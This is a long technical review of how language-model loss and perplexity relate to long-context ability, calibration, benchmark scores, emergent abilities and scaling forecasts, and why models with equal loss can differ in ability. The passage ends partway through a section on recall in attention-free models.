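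LongPPL also depends on which model chooses the key tokens. With Qwen2-72B-Instruct choosing, FILM-7B scores better than Qwen2-7B (2.28 against 2.66), but with Mistral Large 2 the order reverses (2.81 against 2.48). The overall correlations hold when the choosing model changes, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B gave almost the same ones as Qwen2-72B-Instruct. Letting each model choose its own key tokens doesn't work. The nine scores then fall between 1.64 and 1.92, and most are nearly identical. This is to be expected, since a token only qualifies if the choosing model predicts it fairly well, so a weak model's test would leave out the tokens it predicts badly.

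Fang and colleagues also applied the idea to training. They continued training Llama-2-7B on books, weighting each token by how much the full context raised its probability, up to a factor of five. After 200 steps, the model scored 46% on LongEval, compared with 24% with equal weights. The gain on LongBench was much smaller (28.2 against 26.9), and the average over six ordinary short tasks was the same for both. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, also suspect that equal weights in training contribute to models' trouble with long contexts.

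Later users have found limits to LongPPL. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skipped documents with fewer than ten key tokens because their estimates were often unstable and occasionally extremely large. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared measures for ranking styles of step-by-step reasoning, where the texts are short. On a Gemma model, two versions of LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, while plain perplexity reached 0.82. The key tokens have to suit the task, and LongPPL selects ones that suit tasks requiring distant text.

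### How much of a text depends on distant context

In the government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a gain above 2. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Short-Context Dominance*. They started with the last 32 tokens before a prediction and lengthened the context until the model ranked the actual next token first, with a probability at least 0.2 higher than the runner-up's. For 75–80% of the positions they examined, in documents of up to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens were enough.

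But they only examined positions where the model predicted the token correctly and confidently with the full context, which probably favours easy tokens. Their other test measures how much context it takes to approximately reproduce the model's whole set of probabilities. Under a strict similarity standard, far more positions needed a large part of the document.

*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) seems to contradict the idea that only a few tokens matter. Doubling the context length made more than 40% of tokens easier to predict in almost all settings, and these always outnumbered the tokens that became harder. The paper concludes that the fall in perplexity comes from a large number of tokens.

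The findings are compatible, because distant text can make a token slightly easier to predict without being necessary to predict it. Earlier chapters of a novel make its vocabulary and style a little more predictable throughout, while only a few words depend on who was in the room in chapter two. Perplexity is therefore harder to interpret, since a model can lower its average loss through small gains on many tokens and still fail to retrieve a single fact.

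### Low perplexity with the answer out of reach

A more direct test is to remove the information altogether. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* while studying how to run models on longer texts than they saw in training.

Most current models mark positions with rotary embeddings, which rotate the query and key vectors in attention by angles that grow with position. The match between a query and a key then depends on how far apart the tokens are. Some pairs of numbers in the vectors rotate quickly and others slowly. On texts longer than those in training, the slow rotations reach angles that did not occur in training, and the model's predictions break down. YaRN, a popular remedy, slows these rotations further so that the angles stay within the training range.

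Gelberg and colleagues tested YaRN on texts up to twice the training length, along with a baseline that cuts off everything beyond the training length. Both methods kept perplexity steady as the texts grew. They then ran a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a fact in a long text and asks for it at the end. Neither method could retrieve a fact placed far from the question. The baseline had to fail because the fact was no longer in its input, but its perplexity did not reflect this loss.

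This happens because YaRN disturbs some attention heads more than others. Heads that attend to nearby positions, such as the previous token, rely mainly on fast rotations, which YaRN leaves almost unchanged. Heads that attend to matching content rely more on slow rotations, which YaRN does change, and the disturbance grows with distance. The model can therefore still make the local predictions that dominate the average loss, but its attention to distant content shifts.

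Gelberg and colleagues' remedy is to remove the position embeddings near the end of training and continue training briefly without them. On texts of the original length, a half-billion-parameter model trained this way had the same perplexity as one that kept its embeddings. At twice that length, it retrieved the one requested item in 41.6% of 500 trials, compared with 0.5% for the other model with YaRN. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) had already warned that low perplexity on very long inputs may reflect only how well a model captures local information.

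### One flipped bit

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that failures of this kind must exist for a wide class of transformers. The proof uses a task in which the model receives a string of bits followed by a stop symbol and must reproduce the string exactly. Given 01010|, for example, it should output 01010.

Their premise is a continuity theorem that Pasten and colleagues published in 2025. For any tolerance ε, there is a fraction δ such that if two inputs of equal length end in the same symbol and differ in less than δ of their positions, the model's next-token probabilities for them differ by at most ε. Intuitively, attention takes a weighted average over positions. If the attention scores stay within fixed bounds, the largest weight any single position can receive shrinks as the input grows, and so does the influence of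 changing one symbol.

Suppose the model can copy some string α, such as a string of zeros, at every length, always giving the correct bit a probability above one half by some fixed margin. Flipping one bit of α gives a new string β, which at length N differs from α in only 1/N of its positions. Once N is large enough, the flipped bit changes each probability by less than the margin, so the model still gives every bit of α a probability above one half. Given β, it outputs α and gets the flipped bit wrong.

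This mistake barely raises the loss, which Veličković and colleagues call log-perplexity. For β, the loss is an average over N bits, and on N − 1 of them the model does almost as well as on α. The loss on the remaining bit may be large, but it is finite because the proof assumes that the computer never rounds a probability down to zero. Averaging divides this one loss by N, so a large enough N makes its contribution as small as desired.

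Suppose the string has 10,000 bits and the model gives a probability of 0.9999 to each bit of α. When it copies β, it gives only 0.0001 to the flipped bit, a loss of 9.2 nats. The average loss is 0.0001 nats on α and 0.0010 nats on β, and the perplexity on β is 1.001. This looks like near-perfect copying, although the model has failed to copy the string. If the model were completely certain of every bit of α, its log-perplexity on β would tend to zero as the string grew. Otherwise it would approach the model's small average loss on α.

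The theorem applies to decoder-only transformers, the usual design for chatbots, in which each position can use only earlier ones. They must also have compact position embeddings, which include rotary embeddings and most others in common use. The main proof assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable token. A model that samples tokens instead will still usually output α in response to β, provided that the chance of drawing a wrong token anywhere in the string is small.

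The proof also scores each bit given the model's own earlier outputs, whereas ordinary scoring uses the true text. This makes little difference. Under ordinary scoring, the flipped bit enters the context, so the continuity theorem doesn't cover the next prediction. At worst, that adds one more large loss, which the average dilutes in the same way.

Veličković and colleagues checked the result by comparing a string of zeros with the same string ending in a one. In a small transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits, the probabilities for the two inputs grew closer as the strings got longer. The model's chance of copying the second string collapsed, while the two log-perplexities converged. Google's general-purpose model Gemma 3 4B showed the same trends with much more noise. It has a large vocabulary and counts poorly, so it sometimes predicted a new line or the end of its turn before the copy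 was complete, which distorted the measurements.

For an account number or a line of code, one wrong symbol makes the whole copy useless, although the loss does reflect that the model predicted all but one of the bits. Averaging also divides the error on β by N, so during training the signal that would correct this error vanishes as the string grows.

### When the more accurate model has the higher loss

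The copying result depends mainly on averaging, as Veličković and colleagues acknowledge. To examine the logarithm by itself, they consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions and always has the same confidence, 1 − g, in its preferred answer. If it is right in a share a of cases, its loss is:

L = −a ln(1 − g) − (1 − a) ln g

The model assigns the correct answer a probability of 1 − g when it is right and g when it is wrong. The table applies the formula to four invented models.

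| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

B is more accurate than A but has a higher loss. B's loss is 4.6 nats on each mistake, compared with 1.6 for A, and only about 0.2 nats lower than A's on each correct answer. At a confidence of 0.99, B would need an accuracy of about 0.89 to match A's loss. D has the lowest loss of the four, although it is wrong three times as often as C.

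Veličković and colleagues plot iso-perplexity curves, which show the accuracy a model needs at each level of confidence to keep its loss the same. If a model starts out guessing at random, many increases in confidence lower its perplexity only if its accuracy also rises by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. As confidence approaches 1, so does the required accuracy. For an accurate but hesitant model like C, the curve first slopes downwards, so its developers could lower its perplexity by making it more confident even if it became less accurate.

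A good reason to use the logarithm is that, for a given accuracy, the loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy. B assigns 99% probability to answers that are right 85% of the time, which would mislead anyone who relied on its probabilities. Someone who used only its most likely answer would still be better off with B than with A.

Adjusting the models' confidence can also correct the ranking. Dividing a model's logits by a constant, called the temperature, changes its confidence without changing its preferred answer. If every model in the table had a confidence equal to its accuracy, C would have the lowest loss, followed by B and D tied, then A. The logarithm misranks these models only because their confidence differs from their accuracy. But choosing the right temperature requires examples with known answers from the same kind of data, and an evaluator who has those can measure accuracy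 directly.

Models are most likely to be overconfident on unfamiliar data. Veličković and colleagues tested this with the parity task, which involves classifying strings of bits by whether they contain an odd number of ones. They trained a transformer on strings of up to 16 bits for 5,000 steps and saved a copy every 100 steps. They measured each copy's loss and accuracy on new strings of familiar lengths and on strings of 128 bits.

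On familiar lengths, copies with lower loss were reliably more accurate (correlation −0.94). On the long strings, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst losses and was among the most confident. This is good evidence that the problem can occur in practice, but not that it is common. The evidence comes from one small model on a task on which transformers are known to do poorly at new lengths, and successive copies from one training run are not independent.

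### The average or the logarithm

Fang and colleagues argue that perplexity fails on long texts because it averages over unrepresentative tokens, rather than because the logarithmic measure is flawed. Their best evidence is that LongPPL keeps the logarithm and changes only which tokens are averaged, yet its correlations with test scores are close to −1. Veličković and colleagues agree that averaging hides errors but say the logarithm is also at fault, because it favours less confident models.

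The two faults have opposite effects on a confident mistake. The logarithm penalizes it heavily, while averaging spreads the penalty over the whole text. In the copying example, the wrong bit adds 9.2 nats to the total loss. That is negligible when averaged over 10,000 bits, but it would dominate the score in a test with a single yes-or-no answer. Averaging is therefore more likely to make the loss misleading in long documents where few tokens matter, and the logarithm is more likely to do so in short answers on unfamiliar data.

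Some of Fang and colleagues' own results suggest that the logarithm matters in long documents too. When they dropped the requirement that a key token have a probability of at least 13.5%, LongPPL hardly correlated with LongBench scores, plausibly because the tokens this lets in have very large losses that swamp the rest. The extreme values in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* also arose when the average covered only a few tokens. By averaging over key tokens alone, LongPPL removes the dilution, but it also makes the score sensitive to a few large losses, which the probability requirement limits. The average is probably the main fault in Fang and colleagues' setting, but the logarithm can still distort the score after that is corrected.

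### Breaking the loss down by kind of text

A simple way to undo some of the averaging is to report the loss separately for different kinds of text, as the Paloma benchmark does for its many sources. This only works for categories someone thought of in advance. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) instead uses an algorithm to find the categories by looking for groups of similar words that one model predicts better than another.

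Tjuatja and Neubig used about 80 million words of web pages, books, scientific papers, code and encyclopedia articles. For each word, they took a vector of 768 numbers that represents the word in its context, and appended the probabilities that the two models gave the word. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few of 3,000 recurring patterns. One pattern might correspond to exclamation marks after emotional statements. They kept the patterns on which the two models clearly differed. A language model then described each one, and the researchers corrected or discarded the descriptions that didn't fit.

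The chat version of Llama-2-7B, which had post-training on human preferences, had a much worse perplexity per word than the base model, at 13.9 against 9.9. Yet it did better on 17 of the 26 patterns that the method found, including "were" after "if you" and several features of dialogue and storytelling. The base model did better on text such as library records and source credits.

The method also found differences between models with almost the same perplexity. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size differed by less than 0.1 in perplexity, but comparing them produced more patterns than any other comparison. The Llama models were better at quotation marks and many uses of tabs, while the OLMo models were better at other kinds of white space and at semicolons. Some of these differences carried over to the models' own writing. Tjuatja and Neubig tested eight predictions about which of the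 13-billion-parameter models would produce a given string more often, and six had statistically significant support in samples of 500 texts from each model.

The chat version is still the worse predictor on average, with a loss about 0.34 nats per word higher. The count of 17 out of 26 patterns doesn't contradict this, because it doesn't measure how much text the patterns cover. Many of the patterns also concern formatting habits that few users would care about. The results depend on the autoencoder's settings, and Tjuatja and Neubig caution that the automatic descriptions can be inconsistent.

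A breakdown like this can reveal problems that the average hides, such as worse predictions of rare words when developers store a model's weights at lower precision. It works best for generating hypotheses that other methods can test, for instance by comparing the probabilities of two sentences that differ in a single word. It can't correct for overconfidence, because the loss for each group still uses the logarithm. Even if a model assigns higher probability to the words of a dialogue, it may not be able to hold a useful conversation.

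## From loss to test scores

Researchers in speech recognition found in the 1990s that a language model with lower perplexity did not always give a recogniser a lower word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The recognisers of the time combined an acoustic model, which scored how well each possible transcript fitted the sound, with a language model, which scored how plausible the transcript was as text. Perplexity let researchers compare language models with little computation, but users cared about the word error rate.

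One reason is that a recogniser only has to choose between transcripts that sound alike. Getting better at predicting "the" and "of" lowers a language model's perplexity, but it helps the recogniser little if the audio already makes those words clear. It helps more if the model gives "they walked along the beach" a higher probability than "they walked along the peach". Benchmark scores for today's models similarly depend on particular answers, and often on how those answers compare with particular wrong ones.

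### How a loss becomes a right or wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests show the steps most clearly. The evaluator gives the model a question, records the probability it assigns to each answer offered, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. The path from the loss to the score is:

loss on general text → loss on the right answer → the right answer's share of the probability among the answers offered → right or wrong

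The loss on the right answer is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to that answer after the question. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give two reasons why the general loss may not determine the loss on the right answer. First, the general loss is an average over documents whose losses differ. Second, if the training text contains nothing like the question, the loss on the answer depends on how well the model generalises, which can vary with factors other than the general loss, such as the model's size.

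Converting this loss into p, the probability of the right answer, discards no information, since p = exp(−loss). The next step divides p by the sum of the probabilities of all the answers offered, so the wrong answers affect the result. The last step records only whether the right answer has the largest share. The table gives invented figures for a question about which gas plants take in to make sugar.

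| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "carbon dioxide" | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Loss on "carbon dioxide" (nats) | 3.91 | 1.61 |
| Probability of "oxygen" | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Probability of the other two answers together | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Share of "carbon dioxide" among the four | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Result | right | wrong |

The larger model has a much lower loss on the right answer, but it gets the question wrong because the probability of "oxygen" rose even more.

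Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much each step from loss to test score weakens the correlation with training compute. They tested five families of models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, and computed the correlation for each question within each family. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the right answer. Only about 40% did when the score was the right answer's share of the probability given to the listed choices. Scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

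They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each offered answer and the truth (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others). It varies smoothly, so it avoids the sudden switch from wrong to right. But it didn't recover what the previous link had lost, because it still depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong answers. A model that gives the right one of four answers a probability of 0.4 answers correctly if it spreads the rest evenly, but fails if it puts the remaining 0.6 on a single wrong answer.

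Schaeffer and colleagues argue that averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because moving probability from one wrong answer to another changes accuracy only if one of them competes with the right answer. In their data, the probabilities of right and wrong answers tended to rise together as computation grew, but for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. A forecaster would need to predict each wrong answer's probability on each question, and the paper leaves open whether this can be done.

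### Thirty right tokens in a row

Tests that require a written answer lose information in a different way, because one wrong token can spoil the whole answer. Suppose a task requires 30 particular tokens in a row. The model draws each token at random from its probabilities and always gives the right one a probability p. Its loss on the answer is L = −ln p per token, and its chance of success is:

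success = p³⁰ = exp(−30 L)

| Probability of each right token | Loss (nats per token) | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all 30 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 6.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 3.0 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.6 | 55% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.3 | 74% |

(The column of wrong tokens assumes that the evaluator supplies the true text at every position, as in ordinary scoring.)

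Raising p from 0.90 to 0.98 lowers the loss by only 0.085 nats, but it raises success from 4% to 55%. A fall of 0.085 nats always multiplies the chance of success by about 13. Starting from p = 0.80, the same fall would raise success only from 0.1% to 1.6%, which few people would notice. The ability seems to appear suddenly because multiplying by 13 adds more percentage points when the starting success rate is higher.

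For a single question, the formula holds even if some tokens are harder than others, because only the total loss on the answer matters. The average loss over a whole test is less informative. If a model has no loss on half the questions and 0.21 nats per token on the other half, its average loss is 0.105, as in the second row of the table, but it succeeds on about 50% of the questions instead of 4%. The success rate also depends on how the model chooses tokens. A model that always outputs its most probable token would succeed every time at p = 0.60, since the right token would always be the most probable one.

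Gundlach and colleagues apply the same reasoning to tasks with several steps by raising a benchmark score to the power of the number of steps. None of the models in their data scored above 80% on MMLU, so a model would complete a task that required five right answers in a row at most 33% of the time. In their projections, the more steps a task has, the longer a developer with a growing budget stays ahead of one with a fixed budget.

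### The dispute over abrupt abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) drew attention to tasks on which smaller models fail and larger ones suddenly do well. It called these abilities emergent and said that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models. This raised the safety concern that a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps come from the choice of score. They assumed that the loss per token falls smoothly with model size and calculated exact-match accuracy with the power formula above, which produced curves much like the published ones. They acknowledged that the formula wrongly treats errors on different tokens as independent.

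"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the explanation on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose abruptly with model size. On the same outputs, the token edit distance, which counts the changes needed to correct the model's answer, fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. A small test can easily miss this, because a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time will probably get nothing right in 100 attempts.

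Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one collection from the BIG-Bench benchmark appeared under two scores, exact match and right-or-wrong grading of multiple-choice answers. This is only weak evidence that the scores produce the apparent jumps in ability, since most tasks may use those two scores. The jumps of Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used the Brier score instead, which is stronger evidence.

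One objection to partial credit is that it may measure something nobody wants. An addition answer of 1,352 instead of 8,352 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that edit distance correlated poorly with exact answers on a word-unscrambling task. Edit distance improved steadily at first and then levelled off, so it would have been a poor guide to when models would start to solve the task. The 2022 paper also reported three writing tasks where scores still jumped even with partial credit.

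Du and colleagues plotted benchmark scores against loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested copies saved during training on twelve benchmarks. On eight of them, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems. On these, all three models scored at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The value 2.2 applies only to their mixture of text and their tokenizer, but the common threshold is notable because the four tests differ in language and format.

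Du and colleagues also found the threshold on the two exams when they measured the probability of the right answer, which varies smoothly. But the Brier score was already improving before the threshold. They reply that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a better grasp of the task. Arithmetic supports them. Suppose a model knows nothing about four-choice questions and puts 0.7 on one answer at random and 0.1 on each of the others. Its average Brier score is 1.02. If it instead gives every answer 0.25, its score improves to 0.75, although it still knows nothing.

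Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer another explanation. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated the training at each model size with hundreds of random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped. A researcher who trains one model per size would therefore see either a sudden gain or a smooth one, depending on the seeds.

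These clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used the highest loss on any token of the answer, so they did not come from a strict score. They found the same pattern on MMLU after resetting the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and training it further with 80 random seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the new training text, some runs scored near 0% because they never learned to answer in the required format, while others scored 25% or more. The runs also formed two clusters in their loss on the answers. A model three times as large, trained on the same mixture, consistently scored at about chance level or higher.

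The result is hard to explain by the choice of score alone, although repairing a partly reset model differs from training one from scratch. Repeating the full training of a large model 80 times would be far too expensive. Scoring rules probably produce many of the published jumps, but some abilities also seem to either appear in a given training run or not. A jump from 4% to 55% is important to someone who needs all 30 tokens to be right, whatever its cause.

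### Forecasting scores from small models

Developers want to know a large model's scores before they pay to train it. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models (2024) first predicted the loss on a benchmark's correct answers from the amount of computation, then predicted the score from that loss. This separates the relation between computation and loss, which is smoother, from the relation between loss and score, which also depends on the wrong answers and the grading.

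Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often scores follow the loss predictably. Using results for 46 tasks from an earlier project, they checked whether each task's scores formed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. The scores did so on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores got worse with lower loss, rose and fell, were very noisy, had no clear trend, or rose suddenly.

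This failure rate applies to single tasks in one project. The project's researchers had found that an average over dozens of benchmarks was easier to predict than individual tasks. That is consistent with *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, which found a nearly linear relationship between compression and average scores. A developer can therefore forecast the average well and still be wrong about the specific ability they care about.

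The details of a test also affect the trend. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in another, which used different models, prompts and numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie, Hu and Cho excluded another benchmark because the testing software had scored it against the wrong answers.

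Choosing between options may not require forecasting their exact scores. *DataDecide* (2025) studied whether results from small models can predict which collection of training text will produce the best large model. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses the same 25 collections, with small models of 4 to 90 million parameters and target models of 1 billion. Both measure decision accuracy, the share of pairs of collections that rank in the same order with small models as with large ones. The 25 collections form 300 pairs, and random guessing would get about half of them right.

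*DataDecide* found that, at most small scales, the probability of the right answer predicted the order of the data collections at least as well as accuracy did. This makes sense because accuracy barely distinguishes models that are close to guessing, while their probabilities can still improve. Once the small models had used at least about a tenth of the target's computation, accuracy and smooth measures that penalise probability on wrong answers tended to do better. The best measure also depends on the task. HellaSwag, which asks for the likely continuation of a scene, worked well because repeated runs gave similar results. SocialIQA, which asks about social situations, worked well because the collections produced widely different scores.

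### Training data changes what a loss is worth

Other researchers predict one loss from another and leave the final score aside. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found that a simple curve links a model's training loss to its loss on test data:

L_test ≈ K × (L_train − E_train)^κ + E_test

The two E terms are the lowest losses that models trained on a given collection can reach on each kind of text, and K and κ are constants fitted to the data.

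In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used over 6,000 saved copies of models to test what moves this curve. They changed one part of the training at a time and measured the loss on the correct answers to common benchmarks. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially. Model size, context length and training settings had almost no effect, and the tokenizer had little effect when they measured loss in bits per byte. Even replacing a Llama transformer with Mamba, a design without attention, made little difference.

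The table shows some of their results for models of about 420 million parameters, each after training on about 8 billion tokens. The general loss is an average over five collections of text, and the test loss over five benchmarks.

| Training text | Model | General loss | Test loss | Loss on MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
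| C4 (general web pages) | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |

General loss is a poor basis for choosing among the Pile, FineWeb-Edu and C4 as training text. The models trained on the Pile have the lowest general loss, but those trained on FineWeb-Edu predict the right answers far better. The Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu and the one trained on C4 have the same general loss, yet their losses on MMLU answers differ by more than 3 nats.

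In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) assume that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities if their perplexity is equal. They call this the perplexity-capability correspondence and cite the study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues for it. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on right answers, which is only the second step on the way to a score. Their Mamba models never rose above chance on ARC Challenge, although the models' loss on the right answers followed the curve well.

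### When the lower loss picks out the better model

The best evidence that models with equal loss get equal test scores comes from models of one family. Du and colleagues trained 28 models, from 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens, with the same architecture, tokenizer and mixture of text. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whether they reached that loss through greater size or longer training. Published figures for the original Llama models mostly showed the same pattern, but early in training the largest model did worse than the smaller ones at equal loss.

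Models in a family have to share a training method as well as a general design. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that some published models deviated from their curves, possibly because those models used the same weights to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens. They also cite a training method that gradually adds layers to a model and changes how perplexity translates into accuracy.

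Careful tuning matters too, especially for small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained models of 4 to 268 million parameters with many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. When they took the best of 4 or 16 combinations at each size, they could not find a reliable scaling law. The law became clear with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. One small model may therefore have a lower loss than another only because its settings happened to be better.

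The models being compared must be trained on the same text, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues found large shifts when the text differed. Test questions that leak into the training text can also distort the comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected such leakage in one model family that deviated slightly from the others. Models should also share a tokenizer, or evaluators should use bits per byte, which has its own limitations.

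Finally, the text used to measure the loss should resemble the task. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, which tests conversational question answering, the RedPajama models seemed better at a given loss on web text, but the C4 models seemed better at a given loss on computer code. Loss on code is a poor basis for comparing models on English conversation because it depends heavily on how much code was in each model's training data. Loss on the right answers is closer to the task, though it still doesn't account for the wrong answers.

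Even when all these conditions hold, loss ranks models well only if the task is neither too hard nor too easy for them. In Du and colleagues' three larger models, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. On MMLU it was −0.80, because many of the saved copies were still scoring near chance and their order by score was mostly noise.

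## Models with equal loss and different abilities

The loss is a single number, while a model has millions or billions of weights, so a vast number of weight settings give the same loss. Some of these settings amount to the same model. For example, swapping two units of a feed-forward network, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the predictions. Other settings compute the same probabilities in a different way. Two such models get identical scores on any test of their output, but they can respond differently to further training. In most practical cases of equal loss, the models' probabilities differ but the differences cancel in the average loss, so the models can differ in ability even without further training.

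Training ends at only one of these settings. Which one depends on the architecture, the data and the optimiser (the rule that turns the training signal into changes to the weights).

### Same predictions, different vectors

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They used artificial text whose true probabilities they could calculate, so they could train models almost to the entropy floor, where all models must make nearly the same predictions. Their models filled in a hidden token using the text on both sides instead of predicting the next token.

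One data set contained sentences from a random grammar that builds each sentence as a tree. After pretraining, Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes to the models' vectors to identify hidden symbols in the tree. They compared a normally trained model with one given an extra training objective, designed to worsen performance on later tasks without raising the loss. They also tested a hypothetical lookup table whose vectors contain only the true probabilities.

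| | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the spoiling objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the best possible loss but the worst accuracy. The normal model's vectors evidently contain useful information about the sentence that a probe can't easily extract from the predictions alone.

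Liu and colleagues also found differences between models trained in the ordinary way, without an objective meant to spoil their abilities. On two data sets, accuracy rose by 1.6 and 4.0 percentage points after the loss had stopped falling. Larger models beat smaller ones by 2.0 to 6.9 points at nearly the same loss.

They explain the difference in ability by flatness. A model is in a flat region if a small random change to its weights barely raises the loss, and in a sharp region if the change raises the loss a lot. They measured this by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. On a third task, the normal model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the spoiled model had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%.

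Training keeps moving the weights even after the loss has reached its minimum. Each step uses a small random batch of text, and because text is partly unpredictable, almost every batch pulls the weights in some direction. At the minimum, the variance of these pulls in any direction equals the curvature of the loss in that direction. The pulls therefore vary more in sharp regions, and the weights drift towards flatter ones. Liu and colleagues prove this for a simple optimiser with a very small learning rate (the size of each step), assuming that the best weight settings form a smooth connected surface. A larger model can imitate a smaller one by duplicating the smaller model's weights, so its flattest setting should be at least as flat as the smaller model's.

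It is less clear why flat settings should have more useful vectors. Liu and colleagues prove a connection only for a tiny transformer that fills in a missing bracket in balanced strings. The transformer can subtract the number of closing brackets from the number of opening ones, or combine many random units whose contributions partly cancel. Both methods fill in the bracket correctly, but counting is the flatter solution and also works on unbalanced strings. The connection remains a hypothesis for natural text, where models don't reach the lowest possible loss.

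### Recall without attention

Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because it compares every token with every earlier one. Some designs that need less computation are recurrent, meaning they process the text in order and keep a fixed-size summary of it. Others use gated convolutions, which combine earlier tokens using weights that depend on their distance from the current token. These weights are fixed by training, so they are the same for every text. A gate then multiplies the result by numbers computed from the input.

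In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models, some with attention and some without, on the Pile. They looked separately at tokens that a model could predict by recalling earlier text. For example, if "Tim Rice" has already appeared, a model can predict "Rice" the next time it reads "Tim". They counted a token as a recall token if it completed a pair of tokens that had occurred earlier in the text but at most 1,250 times in training. Such tokens made up 6.4% of the text. The table gives perplexities for models with about 360 million parameters.

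| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |

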